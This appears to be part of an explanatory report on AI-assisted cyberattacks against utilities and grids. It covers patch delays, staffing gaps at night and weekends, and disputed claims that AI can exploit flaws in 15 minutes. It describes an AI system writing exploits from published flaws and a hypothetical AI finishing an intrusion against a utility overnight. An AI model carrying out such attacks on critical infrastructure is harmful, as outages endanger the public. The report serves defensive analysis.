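Organisations have become slower at installing security fixes while attackers have become faster at exploiting flaws. The median time to finish installing a fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, as cited by The Costa Rica News. The figure covers organisations of all kinds, and utilities may take longer because they have to plan outages.

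Rushing updates also carries risks. US officials linked rushed updates to several recent failures, including disruptions to air traffic and an internal NSA network, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of a Financial Times analysis. A faulty update to a grid control system could cause the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent.

Operators can save time by fixing only the flaws that an attacker could use. IT Brief UK reports that Frenos says its software reviewed more than 12,000 vulnerability findings from one customer's industrial systems and identified eight that were exploitable in that network. If that is right, the customer could start with less than 0.1% of the list. But Frenos is describing its own product, and the result may not apply to other networks. Choosing which flaws to fix first would also not secure devices that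 accept commands from anyone.

Many operators lack the staff and money to do much more. Sabin notes that even testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt essential services. An unsuccessful attack may also interrupt them, because some industrial equipment malfunctions when it receives unexpected traffic. An AI that quickly tries thousands of actions could therefore cause an outage by accident, without gaining control of anything.

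Staffing matters most outside office hours. If an AI got into a small utility's office network at 18:00 on a Friday and needed 15.4 hours to finish its attack, the median in AISI's hardest range, it would be done at about 9:24 on Saturday. If the utility's only security specialist was away until Monday, the utility would have almost no chance to stop the attack, however good that specialist was. Outside monitoring services can cover nights and weekends, but someone at the utility still has to be available to decide what to disconnect.

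### Where practitioners disagree

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, made the most dramatic claim about speed. In a commentary for the trade magazine POWER, he wrote that AI can "discover and exploit vulnerabilities within 15 minutes", while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He gave no source for the 15-minute figure.

The number may come from two earlier findings, though neither supports the full claim. One is from valmarelox's blog post *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, which describes a system that wrote working exploits in 10 to 15 minutes for about $1 each. The system started from published descriptions of flaws in open-source software, along with the fixes, rather than discovering flaws itself. It tested its exploits on small programs it had written. The post mentions ten successes.

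The other possible origin is a 2022 report by Palo Alto Networks. Computing's *15 minutes* summarises the report's finding that attackers typically start scanning the internet for a flaw within 15 minutes after the flaw is announced. Scanning only identifies computers that might have the flaw, and the finding predates the AI agents that Simonovich was writing about.

Anthropic's tests suggest that 15 minutes is enough to understand some published flaws but not to build most working exploits. Even an exploit built in 15 minutes might only give an attacker a foothold in an office network. The other half of Simonovich's comparison describes the slow cases, and most organisations in the SANS survey detected and fixed their incidents much faster.

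Frenos emphasises planning and patience more than speed. Thomas's point about patience is plausible, but his company's study tested whether models could plan an attack, not whether they could stay hidden for weeks. Key4biz adds that the study distinguished between finding a successful plan at least once and doing so reliably. Occasional success could be enough for an attacker who can test plans in a simulator, but not for one who has to act on the first plan.

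Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace is more cautious about how much AI changes. She told Sabin that AI gives attackers "more speed and reach" but that utilities still have long-standing problems, such as exposed equipment and systems they can't simply switch off. The water attacks of 2026 fit her view, since attackers seem to have got in through internet-connected controllers. Disconnecting such a controller from the internet makes it harder for attackers to reach, whether or not they use AI.

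Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, thinks the danger is smaller than people like to imagine but greater than most realise. According to Adevărul, he worries that talk of AI acting alone distracts from attacks that people are already carrying out. But he expects cyberattacks on industrial systems to kill people. He thinks Russian groups could feed what they learned from attacking Ukraine's grid into an AI model and use the model to prepare larger attacks.

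Lee's argument is the most relevant to grids because it concerns the knowledge attackers have found hardest to get. According to SecurityBrief US, Dragos has also reported that a group linked to the Ukrainian attacks studied American industrial devices between March and July 2025 and scanned "entire control loops". An AI could help the group interpret such data. Nobody has shown publicly that a model trained on one country's grid attacks would do much better against another country's equipment.

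All four companies gain customers when utilities worry about attacks. Siemens Energy sells an industrial network monitoring service that Simonovich has promoted. Frenos sells simulated attacks on copies of customers' networks, and IT Brief UK reports that its annual recurring revenue has grown more than tenfold since the start of 2025. Darktrace sells software meant to contain attacks in the office network before they reach industrial equipment. Dragos sells industrial monitoring, and its announcement for a talk says that Lee also does non-public work with leading AI companies (Dragos).

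These interests don't all favour exaggerating AI. Lee plays down the idea of an AI that acts alone, and Cunningham stresses problems that are older than AI, but their companies can sell protection against attacks with or without AI. Simonovich recommends basic measures such as separated networks and monitoring, which also help against slower attacks, so a utility can act on his advice without first settling the argument about speed.

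Charl van der Walt's team at Orange Cyberdefense, another security company, identified about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026. Adevărul reports that none of the incidents the team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. Google reported its autonomous system less than two months later. Both findings can be true, because extortion is only one kind of attack and victims usually can't see whether a person or a program chose the attacker's next step.
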